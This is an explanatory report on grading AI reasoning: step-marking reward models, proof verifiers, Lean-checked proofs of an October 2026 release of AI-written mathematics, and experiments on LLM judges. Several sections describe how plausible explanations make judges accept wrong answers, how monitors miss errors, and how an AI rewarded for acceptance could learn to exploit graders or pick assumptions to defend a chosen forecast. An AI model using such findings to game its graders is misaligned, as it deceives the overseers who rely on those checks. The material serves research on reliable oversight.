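After the first step of the flawed loan solution, most continuations would correctly halve $40 million and get the wrong answer, $20 million, so the step would get a low mark. A false step that didn't stop continuations from reaching the right answer would get a high mark. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, these marks still depend on a known answer, so they can't help when nobody knows the answer.

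*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that step-marking models are good at choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only for this and did not train the model that wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues did train theirs, for up to five rounds, and reasoning errors stayed below 6%. Exploitation of the step marks may become serious only under much heavier training. This fits the concern about the forecasting tournament that grades are a better guide to finished work than to work produced to earn good grades.

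Rewarding answers creates problems for anyone who wants to read the reasoning. An early version of DeepSeek's model mixed languages as it worked, and a later reward for sticking to one language slightly reduced performance. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that answer-based rewards also encourage models to guess candidates and test them, because the reward doesn't distinguish a derived answer from one found by searching. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter scheme, much like hybrid accountability, that rewards a right answer only if every step passes a check. This scheme requires a reliable way to check the steps.

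### Grading proofs that have no final answer

A proof often has no final number to compare with an answer key. Computers can check proofs written in a formal language, but mathematicians mostly write in prose. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after its earlier model, DeepSeek therefore went back to grading the reasoning. The team observed that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted other proofs as valid despite obvious flaws.

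The new verifier reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but details are missing, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians first scored a sample of AI-written proofs, and the verifier earned a reward for matching them:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier could still correctly give a bad proof 0 while reporting a flaw that wasn't there, so the grader itself could reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weaker evidence of better reports than it looks, because the second model that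 gave the ratings was also used to train the verifier.

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier supplying the reward. The writer also had to assess its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × (score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the writer accurately reports its flaws and 0 if the writer claims it is perfect. The scoring therefore rewards admitting failure, though much less than it rewards a correct proof.

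As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier read each new proof many times and used the second model to check any flaws it reported. A confirmed flaw lowered the proof's label. If no reading found a genuine flaw, the proof was labeled 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human labels.

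Repeated reading helps most when each reading has some independent chance of catching the error. If that chance is 10%, 64 readings will all miss the error only about once in 850 cases (0.9⁶⁴). If the model consistently misses that kind of error, 64 readings are hardly better than one.

The final system searched for proofs that passed all 64 readings, and mathematicians graded the results. It fully solved 20 of 24 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 readings, and on the other problems the writer could usually identify the real gaps in its own proofs. This is strong evidence that grades for reasoning can stay accurate after a system has been trained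 to earn them, because experts confirmed the successes. But 24 problems is a small sample, and competition problems are known to have solutions of manageable length.

### Proof graders in 2026

Grading proofs is demanding even for people. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs, and a third expert settled disagreements between two graders. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to six American olympiad problems, making 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Two experts scored them from 0 to 7. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76. None of 20 AI models agreed with the expert grades as closely as the two experts agreed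 with each other.

Combining judgments helps, as it did with human raters. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared AI grades with human grades on 90 proofs. A single grade from the model Nemotron correlated with the human grade at 0.563, and the average of five Nemotron grades correlated at 0.726. Those two figures imply that Nemotron's repeated grades correlate with each other at about 0.5, so averaging even an unlimited number of them would raise the correlation with the human grade to only about 0.79. Combining Nemotron with a different model, Gemini, raised it above 0.8, presumably because the two models made somewhat different mistakes.

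Grading a proof as simply pass or fail can be cheap. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best inexpensive models matched leading ones in agreement with human verdicts, at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote made a pass more trustworthy but rejected more valid proofs than a majority vote did. Unanimity therefore suits an overseer whose main concern is to avoid accepting a false proof.

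Graders also differ in how generous they are. Gemini 2.5 gave the same 90 proofs an average of 0.34 points more than Gemini 3.1 did. This matters when comparing systems that had different graders, but less in training. DeepSeek's method, for example, compares each solution with others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

*QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model to write proofs, using a kind of training that is not affected by adding a point to every reward. It therefore chose its grader with a measure that ignores such constant shifts. In this kind of training, a grader's ability to tell good proofs from bad ones matters more than its strictness.

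### Finding the first wrong step

A grader can correctly reject a proof without knowing where it fails, so *FaithSieve* (2026) separates binary accuracy, which measures whether a system can tell valid proofs from invalid ones, from exact accuracy, which also requires the system to identify the first wrong step. Finding that step is a different skill from solving the problem. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found that the two were strongly linked, but that models sometimes misplaced the error in someone else's solution to a problem they had solved, and sometimes correctly marked a solution to a problem they had failed to solve. The latter cases count against the strongest version of Dunning's claim, that evaluators can't judge work beyond their own ability.

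In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) came closer to the overseer's position by withholding the answers. They collected 237 AI-written solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists, an AI debate and the lead author's final rulings established which solutions contained an error and where it first appeared. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two.

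Eight AI monitors then looked for errors. On average they caught 62% of the flawed solutions and correctly passed 66% of the sound ones, but they named the exact first error in only 26% of the flawed ones. Here is how four of them did, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates and "accept" meaning that the monitor reported no error:

| Monitor | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | d′ | c |
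|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96% | 27% | 2.36 | −0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 23% | 1.66 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 35% | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8% | 3% | 0.49 | +1.67 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught nearly every flawed solution, but only because it rejected almost every solution. It was no better than Llama at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. Fable 5 was far better than either, but it still accepted more than a quarter of the flawed solutions.

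The 26% partly reflects how hard the task is. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. On the 19 flawed solutions where every source of labels chose the same step, the monitors found that step 38% of the time.

Giving the monitors the correct answer helped them catch solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped them find errors in solutions with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues then told seven monitors that a solution's wrong answer was "known correct", and the share of flawed solutions they caught fell by 66 percentage points. Monitors passed 55% of these solutions even when they had earlier found the exact wrong step unaided. This is also a reason to be cautious about the older training data, because Lightman's labellers saw the final answers. Nobody has tested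 whether people are swayed as strongly. Answer keys can also be wrong, and the researchers found defects in 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely.

### When a step is neither true nor false

Grading each step has worked best where every step is either true or false and a false one invalidates the argument. Agents that browse, run programs and send messages are harder to grade. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model graded 81.6% of such agents' steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single action in this kind of work often isn't clearly right or wrong, so graders have to estimate its correctness from the eventual outcome.

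The finance ministry's two pages contain both kinds of step. The official can check whether the AI has copied the bond schedule correctly and added the figures up correctly, and should reject a forecast that depends on a false figure. But a sentence such as "the election makes default more likely" doesn't specify how much more likely, so an expert could agree with it and still forecast 5% or 40%. Even if a step-marking model gave an accurate probability that each sentence was true, multiplying these probabilities would at best give the chance that the two pages contain no false statement, and the official still wouldn't know whether 15% was a good forecast.

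## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and computer-checked proof

An ordinary computer program can check all of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. This check is stricter than grading by any expert or trained model. A large release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 included some papers with such proofs and some without.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372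 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

### Reading work that is mostly correct

In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Eight months later, experts had 722 manuscripts to review, including one of 199 pages.

A wrong sign is hard to spot because it changes only one character, and the surrounding argument reads as fluently as before. Someone who read only one of the two dependent papers could also have found no error in its steps, because the error was in a construction the paper relied on. Other papers in the release have similar dependencies. For example, a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release.

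Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. By 12 November, there were still three withdrawals. Fatal errors are therefore probably rare, although some may have gone unreported in papers that nobody has read closely.

When errors are rare, a larger share of a reader's objections will be mistaken. About 400 of the manuscripts came without computer-checkable code. Suppose that eight of those are fatally flawed, and that a reader catches five of the eight but wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. The reader will raise about 25 objections, 20 of them mistaken, and will still accept three false proofs. These rates are invented, but when most of the work is correct, many objections will be mistaken unless the reader very rarely objects to sound proofs.

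Expert readers have missed small errors in published mathematics too. The company Axiom Math recently produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. The experts who relied on those papers were right about the theorem despite the errors. They may have been judging whether an argument could be made to work, which is reasonable but a weaker check than verifying every step.

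Experts can also read a proof and fail to reach a verdict. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check settled whether the proof was correct in November 2026.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians use Lean more than any other language for computer-checked proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he chose it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked, and that he now uses AI to verify his own papers.

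Here is a small theorem: the difference of two even whole numbers is even. The usual proof takes one line. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then m − n = 2(a − b). In Lean it could look like this:

```
theorem difference_even (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Int, m - n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a - b, by omega⟩
```

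1. The first three lines are the statement. "Int" means a whole number, positive, negative or zero, and "∃" means "there exists". The second line assumes that m and n are each twice some whole number, and the third line claims that m − n is too.
2. The two lines beginning "obtain" give the names a and b to the halves of m and n.
3. The last line offers a − b as the half of m − n. A routine called "omega" works out the arithmetic and produces a detailed proof that the two sides match.
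4. Lean's kernel, a small program that does nothing but check proofs, goes through the detailed version. It accepts the theorem only if every inference follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already accepted.

Now suppose the author makes a sign error and writes a + b in the last line. With m = 10 and n = 4, the halves are 5 and 2, so the proof would need 6 to equal 14. The routine finds no proof and Lean reports an error, even though the theorem is true.

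Clear writing, a famous author or extra length doesn't make the kernel more likely to accept a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It ran to about 13 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. By November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. To be sure of the result, mathematicians only have to trust the kernel and understand the theorem's statement.

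This makes the kernel unusually safe to use as a reward. An AI can exploit a learned grader's mistakes, but if the kernel is correct and the statement is fixed, the AI can get the reward only by proving the statement.

Kernels can have bugs, and AI agents are good at finding them. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published accounts of kernel flaws in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which lets users recheck a proof with several separately built kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that the kernel cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. This kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A false proof would have to get past every kernel. That is much less likely than several human readers making the same mistake, because the developers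 built the kernels partly to avoid shared bugs.

### What people still have to judge

Formal checking settles whether the proof is correct, but people must still decide whether the formal statement means the same as the English one. Lean's reference manual gives this match as a condition for the check to be meaningful.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a careless translation. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out positive whole-number solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The translation lets a, b and c be natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass.

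That slip is fairly harmless, since it made the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse, because the proof succeeds without any warning. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* counts vacuous statements, whose assumptions nothing can satisfy, among these mistakes. For instance, the kernel would accept a proof of the real theorem "every prime above 2 is odd", but it would also accept a proof of "every prime above 2 that is divisible by 4 is odd", which is true only because there are no such primes.

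About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Xena sees no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. But an overseer who assumed that Lean code always covered a paper's main result would have been wrong about one time in eight. The raters of intelligence reports similarly complained that their scale rewarded a feature just for being present.

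The comparison takes more work for some theorems than for others. The 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a specialist can check nine lines instead of 199 pages. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

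Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the classification's statement is right. The proof does rule out many possible mistakes. If a definition left out one of the groups, for example, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem would be weaker than intended and could still have a valid proof.

Software can at least stop an AI from proving a different statement from the one it was given. One tool that does this is listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The overseer puts the statement in one file and the AI puts its proof in another. The tool then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement and adds no axioms beyond those the overseer allowed. The overseer still has to write the right statement, which may take an expert if the theorem is long and technical.

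Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result matters, since the kernel accepts trivial theorems as well as deep ones. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected practical benefits once mathematicians understood the ideas behind them. A formal proof that nobody can read does little to help them understand those ideas. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but warn that a rushed and poorly done effort could cause lasting damage.

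### Could other fields have a Lean?

Formal proof is the limiting case in which grading the reasoning establishes that the answer is correct, provided the formal statement faithfully expresses the original problem. This works because the conclusion follows entirely from premises everyone has agreed on, and a machine can check every step. A field whose conclusions don't follow entirely from agreed premises can't get the same guarantee, however good its software.

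Software comes closest, because a program is a precise object and people can prove things about what it does. The new Lean kernel is an example, although de Moura points out that the compiler that builds it may still have bugs. Ordinary applications are harder. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean, with proofs of a few properties and conventional engineering and tests for the rest. Proving that "users can publish an article" would require an exact definition of every part of that statement, and the users might turn out to want something else.

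Parts of other fields have the right form too. Lean could check that a tax calculation follows a set of formal rules, or that the payments in a bond schedule add up. In medicine, it could check the arithmetic of a diagnosis. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. The chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease is

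(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%

A formal proof of this would be beyond dispute. But if 10% of the patients at this clinic have the disease, the same formula gives 53%. Doctors have to study patients to find out which figure applies, and the proof would be valid either way.

A forecast, too, can follow validly from false premises. Lean could verify the odds calculated from the three reports on the country's reserves, but it couldn't detect that all three repeated the same press release. The finance ministry could ask the AI to state every assumption formally and prove that together they imply a 15% chance of default. That would rule out mistakes in the derivation and give the official an explicit list of assumptions to question. But an AI that wanted to defend 60% could choose different assumptions and supply an equally valid proof.

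In policy advice, people also disagree about the goal. Even if the ministry knew the exact chance of default, its decision to lend would depend on how much it valued stability in the neighbouring country compared with its own taxpayers' money. A proof could show which choice follows from a given set of weights, but the ministry would have to choose the weights.

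## Language models judging answers that come with explanations

No proof checker can assess the 15% chance of default, but the finance ministry could ask a second AI to read the two pages and decide whether to accept them. Developers already use language models as judges when testing and training other models, and the judge often sees an explanation along with the answer. Three experiments from 2026 measured how the explanation affects judges by giving them the same answers with different text attached.

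### A plausible explanation makes most judges more lenient

Cai and colleagues asked 14 models that can read images to judge GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 180 questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. Of these answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The judges saw the picture, the question and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, but not the correct answer. In some conditions they also saw an explanation of 80 to 100 words.

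For the "plain" condition, GPT-5.4 mini looked at the picture again and justified its answer. In one explanation, about a chart of GDP per person, it wrote that Pakistan's line is lowest at the right-hand edge and Ethiopia's is just above it, so Ethiopia is second from the bottom. The model wrote such explanations for both right and wrong answers, so a judge could learn from them only by checking their claims against the picture.

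| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Deliberately persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text with no specifics | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
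| Reasoning taken from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Judges given a plain explanation rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Their decision criterion shifted clearly towards acceptance, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) showed no clear change. Judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had themselves called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added. They accepted only 10% when the generic text was added instead, so random variation between runs explains little of this change.

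The last two rows of the table suggest that the judges were responding to the content of the explanations. Generic text about examining the image carefully and weighing "all relevant factors" made judges very slightly stricter. Reasoning borrowed from another question about the same kind of picture made all 14 judges much stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers. An explanation therefore made judges more lenient only if it supported the particular answer.

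Cai and colleagues tested 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, expert endorsement and threats. On average, these worked no better than a plain explanation. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Screening out manipulative language would therefore have given an overseer little protection. However, the instructions forbade the writer to invent visual details, so outright lies might have worked better.

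Two judges did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion moved slightly towards rejection, by about the same amount whether the text was specific or generic, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on it. Plain explanations raised GPT-5.6 Luna's d′, its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, by 0.50, but generic text also raised it by 0.29, so part of the gain may have come from having any text at all. On a second set of pictures, explanations made Luna more lenient too.

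### What leniency does to the accepted answers

Suppose a judge with the average rates from the table grades 1,000 answers. If p is the share of answers that are right, H the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)F / [(1 − p)F + pH]

Without an explanation, H is 0.767 and F is 0.576. With a plain explanation, they rise to 0.874 and 0.703.

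| Right answers in the 1,000 | Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 384 | 288 | 42.9% | 60% |
| 500 | Plain | 437 | 352 | 44.6% | 59% |
| 900 | None | 690 | 58 | 7.7% | 73% |
| 900 | Plain | 787 | 70 | 8.2% | 82% |

Explanations hardly change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because they lead the judge to accept more right answers as well. But about 22% more wrong answers get through, which matters if each one does damage. The acceptance rate would also mislead anyone who used it to estimate how good the AI was. When half the answers are right, the judge accepts 67% of them all without explanations and 79% with them.

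When 90% of the answers are right, explanations raise the judge's accuracy from 73% to 82%, but only because the judge accepts more answers. Accepting every answer would score 90%.

The same illusion appears in real data. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed ten judges either a model's final answer alone or the answer with its full chain of reasoning. On 500 primary-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B, a small judge, was correct 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it. But 94% of the answers were right. Of the 30 wrong ones, the judge accepted 12 without the reasoning and 26 with it. The judge also accepted more than a hundred right answers that it had rejected without the reasoning, so the reasoning may have helped it somewhat, but 30 wrong answers are too few to tell.

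### Explanations can also make judges stricter

Chen and colleagues tested whether a detailed account of careful checking would make a judge more likely to miss errors or more suspicious. They built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one of them, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An AI recommends either Le Sel, which meets all three requirements, or Chateau West, which is too expensive. The judge sees seven review excerpts, including a complaint about an "$80 substandard meal for two", so it always has the evidence against the wrong recommendation.

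The judges saw each recommendation either alone or with an account of how the AI had reached it. The accounts ranged from a four-step summary to an eight-step version that claimed to have rechecked the requirement the restaurant might fail. They didn't hide any errors from the five judges, who rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations shown alone and 100% of those shown with the most elaborate account.

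Three of the judges also rejected far more correct recommendations. Much of the trouble came from the way the researchers displayed the reviews. In half the trials, the excerpts did not show which restaurant they described, and in those trials about 60% of the reasons for rejecting correct work mentioned this. Adding the restaurant's name removed that complaint completely, but rejections still rose as the accounts grew more elaborate:

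| Judge | Correct work rejected, reviews unnamed: no account → most elaborate | Correct work rejected, reviews named: no account → most elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

With the names added, about half of the remaining objections were that no review positively confirmed some requirement, which these judges treated as proof that the work was wrong. The two Claude Opus models changed much less. Qwen3-Next's reported confidence was not a useful sign of its mistakes, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

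With the reviews unnamed, the five judges' combined criterion rose from +0.94 to +1.58, while d′ moved from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the judges' strictness but not their discriminability. The shift in strictness is clear, but the evidence on discriminability is weaker because the errors were so easy to catch. The judges caught all of the roughly 285 errors shown with the most elaborate account. Since z(1) is infinite, the researchers had to substitute a rate slightly below 100%, and how far below depends on the number of trials. With ten times as many trials and still no misses, the same formula would have given a d′ of about 3.3. The experiment shows that an account of checking doesn't make judges overlook evidence in front of them, but it can't show what happens when the error is hard to find.

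### Why the direction changes

Both experiments tested Gemma 3 27B. In the picture experiment, a plain explanation cut the share of right answers it rejected from 33% to 18%. In the restaurant experiment, the most elaborate explanation raised that share from 37% to 58%. So whether an explanation raises or lowers the share can't depend on the model alone.

Judges could check explanations more easily in the restaurant task than in the picture task. Gemma answered only 41% of the picture questions correctly on its own, so it often had little independent basis for rejecting an explanation's claims. In the restaurant task, it could find the decisive fact in a short list of reviews, and each extra claim in the explanation was another that it could check and might fail to confirm.

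The texts also differed in content. The plain explanations gave evidence by describing what was supposedly in the picture, while the accounts of checking mostly asserted that the AI had done its work. The accounts were therefore more like the generic text in the picture experiment, which also made judges more likely to reject answers, though only slightly. The instructions may have mattered too. Chen and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, while Cai and colleagues simply asked whether the answer was correct. No experiment has varied these features separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

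Tu and colleagues found that the effect of seeing a model's reasoning also depends on the judge's ability. They had judges grade Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning made weak judges accept more answers, while the two strongest-performing judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted far fewer. Claude's verdicts matched the truth 75.8% of the time without the reasoning and 84.0% with it. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence.

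Their published figures allow a closer look, because they can be converted into acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Each cell gives the result with the answer alone, then with the reasoning:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
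| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |

Claude's gain came from being stricter, which raises accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. If 90% had been right, and Claude had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, reading the reasoning would have lowered its accuracy from 89% to 60%. For all ten judges, d′ was lower on these questions with the reasoning than without it. Only 116 of the answers were right, so the fall for any single judge could be chance, but there is no sign that reading the reasoning helped even the strong judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

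Strong judges still took the reasoning into account. On the Toyota question, the model answered 1958 but noted in its reasoning that some sources gave 1957, the correct year, and strong judges rejected the answer. This much visible doubt is a good reason to be suspicious of an answer, but a small model may express similar doubts before reaching a right answer, and a judge that penalises doubt will reject that answer too. Every judge became more lenient when the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, perhaps because its reasoning looked more orderly.

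Tu and colleagues also tested the effect of form directly by adding true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, while keeping the answers the same. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers without these sentences, 18.4% with four of them at the start of the reasoning, and 39.2% with the same four at the end.

### Correcting the criterion

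Cai and colleagues tried to undo the shift by adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. These judges had rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that came without explanations, but only 24.4% when the explanations were persuasive. Telling the judges to be conservative raised the rate to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, had almost no effect.

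The two better instructions also made judges reject slightly more right answers. Calculated from the average rates, d′ stays between 0.51 and 0.55 throughout, so the instructions' main effect was to undo part of the shift. Hiding the explanation undid all of it without reducing discriminability, so leaving out the reasoning was an overseer's best option in this experiment. Results varied a lot between judges, though. The conservative instruction nearly doubled one judge's rejection of wrong answers and slightly lowered another's.

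A fixed correction has another problem, because real answers come with explanations of varying quality. In the picture experiment, judges favoured right answers among those with the same kind of explanation, but they accepted 70% of wrong answers with a plain explanation and only 46% of right answers with reasoning from another question. A shift in the judges' criterion is harmless when every answer has the same kind of explanation, but when explanations vary, it makes judges fail to tell right answers from wrong ones. An AI rewarded for acceptance would have a reason to learn which kind of explanation makes judges more lenient.

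### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

Working out the answer first helps a judge only if it can get the answer right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 questions, most of them written by finance professionals. One question is how much a company should record in its accounts for 2023 if it leases telephones for two years from 1 April for $21,000 in total. The lease costs $10,500 a year and covers nine months of 2023, so the answer is $7,875. A judge that forgot about the nine months would expect $10,500, so it would reject a correct response and accept one with the same mistake.

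Experts graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of those models then acted as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had been able to answer. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair, its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, depended heavily on this:

| What GPT-4o could compare the responses with | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
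|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When given an expert's answer, GPT-4o graded the questions it had gotten wrong almost as well as the others (bottom row). This suggests that it graded them poorly without one because it lacked the correct answer, not because they were harder for anyone to grade. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, graded better with the experts' answers than GPT-4o did without them.

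These results partly support Dunning's claim that evaluators can't judge work beyond their own ability. A kappa of 0.30 is poor but better than chance, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.39 on questions it had failed. Another judge, Phi 4, did no better than chance. All five judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer more of these questions, but they will have the same difficulty with harder ones.

Explanations can sway judges even on questions they can answer themselves. Cai and colleagues also tested the judges on 70 easy picture questions, 93% of which they could answer without help. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when the answers came alone, and 77% when a persuasive explanation came with them. The drop was smaller than on the harder questions.

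A judge that can't solve the problem may use the AI's explanation in place of the missing reference answer. If so, the explanation's correctness matters a great deal. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references containing a subtle error, the judges' average agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference. The references that developers use are not always right. Of 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for an established set of test questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

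The ministry can give its judge the bond schedule and the country's reserve figures, which would help it check the parts of the two pages that have known answers. The ministry has no reference answer for the 15% forecast, so a judge that couldn't have made the forecast itself would mostly be relying on the AI's own argument for it.

### Right verdicts for poor reasons

A judge can also be right without identifying what makes an answer good. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons for preferring one response to another with those of human experts. They broke each expert's explanation into separate points, asked the model for its five main reasons, and had another model count how many of the expert's points appeared among them.

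One pair of responses came from a request for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B because response A broke the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's explanation included A's length and the missing name, and it matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini's reasons for choosing B included its emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". The heading was accurate, but o3-mini seems to have relied on it instead of counting.

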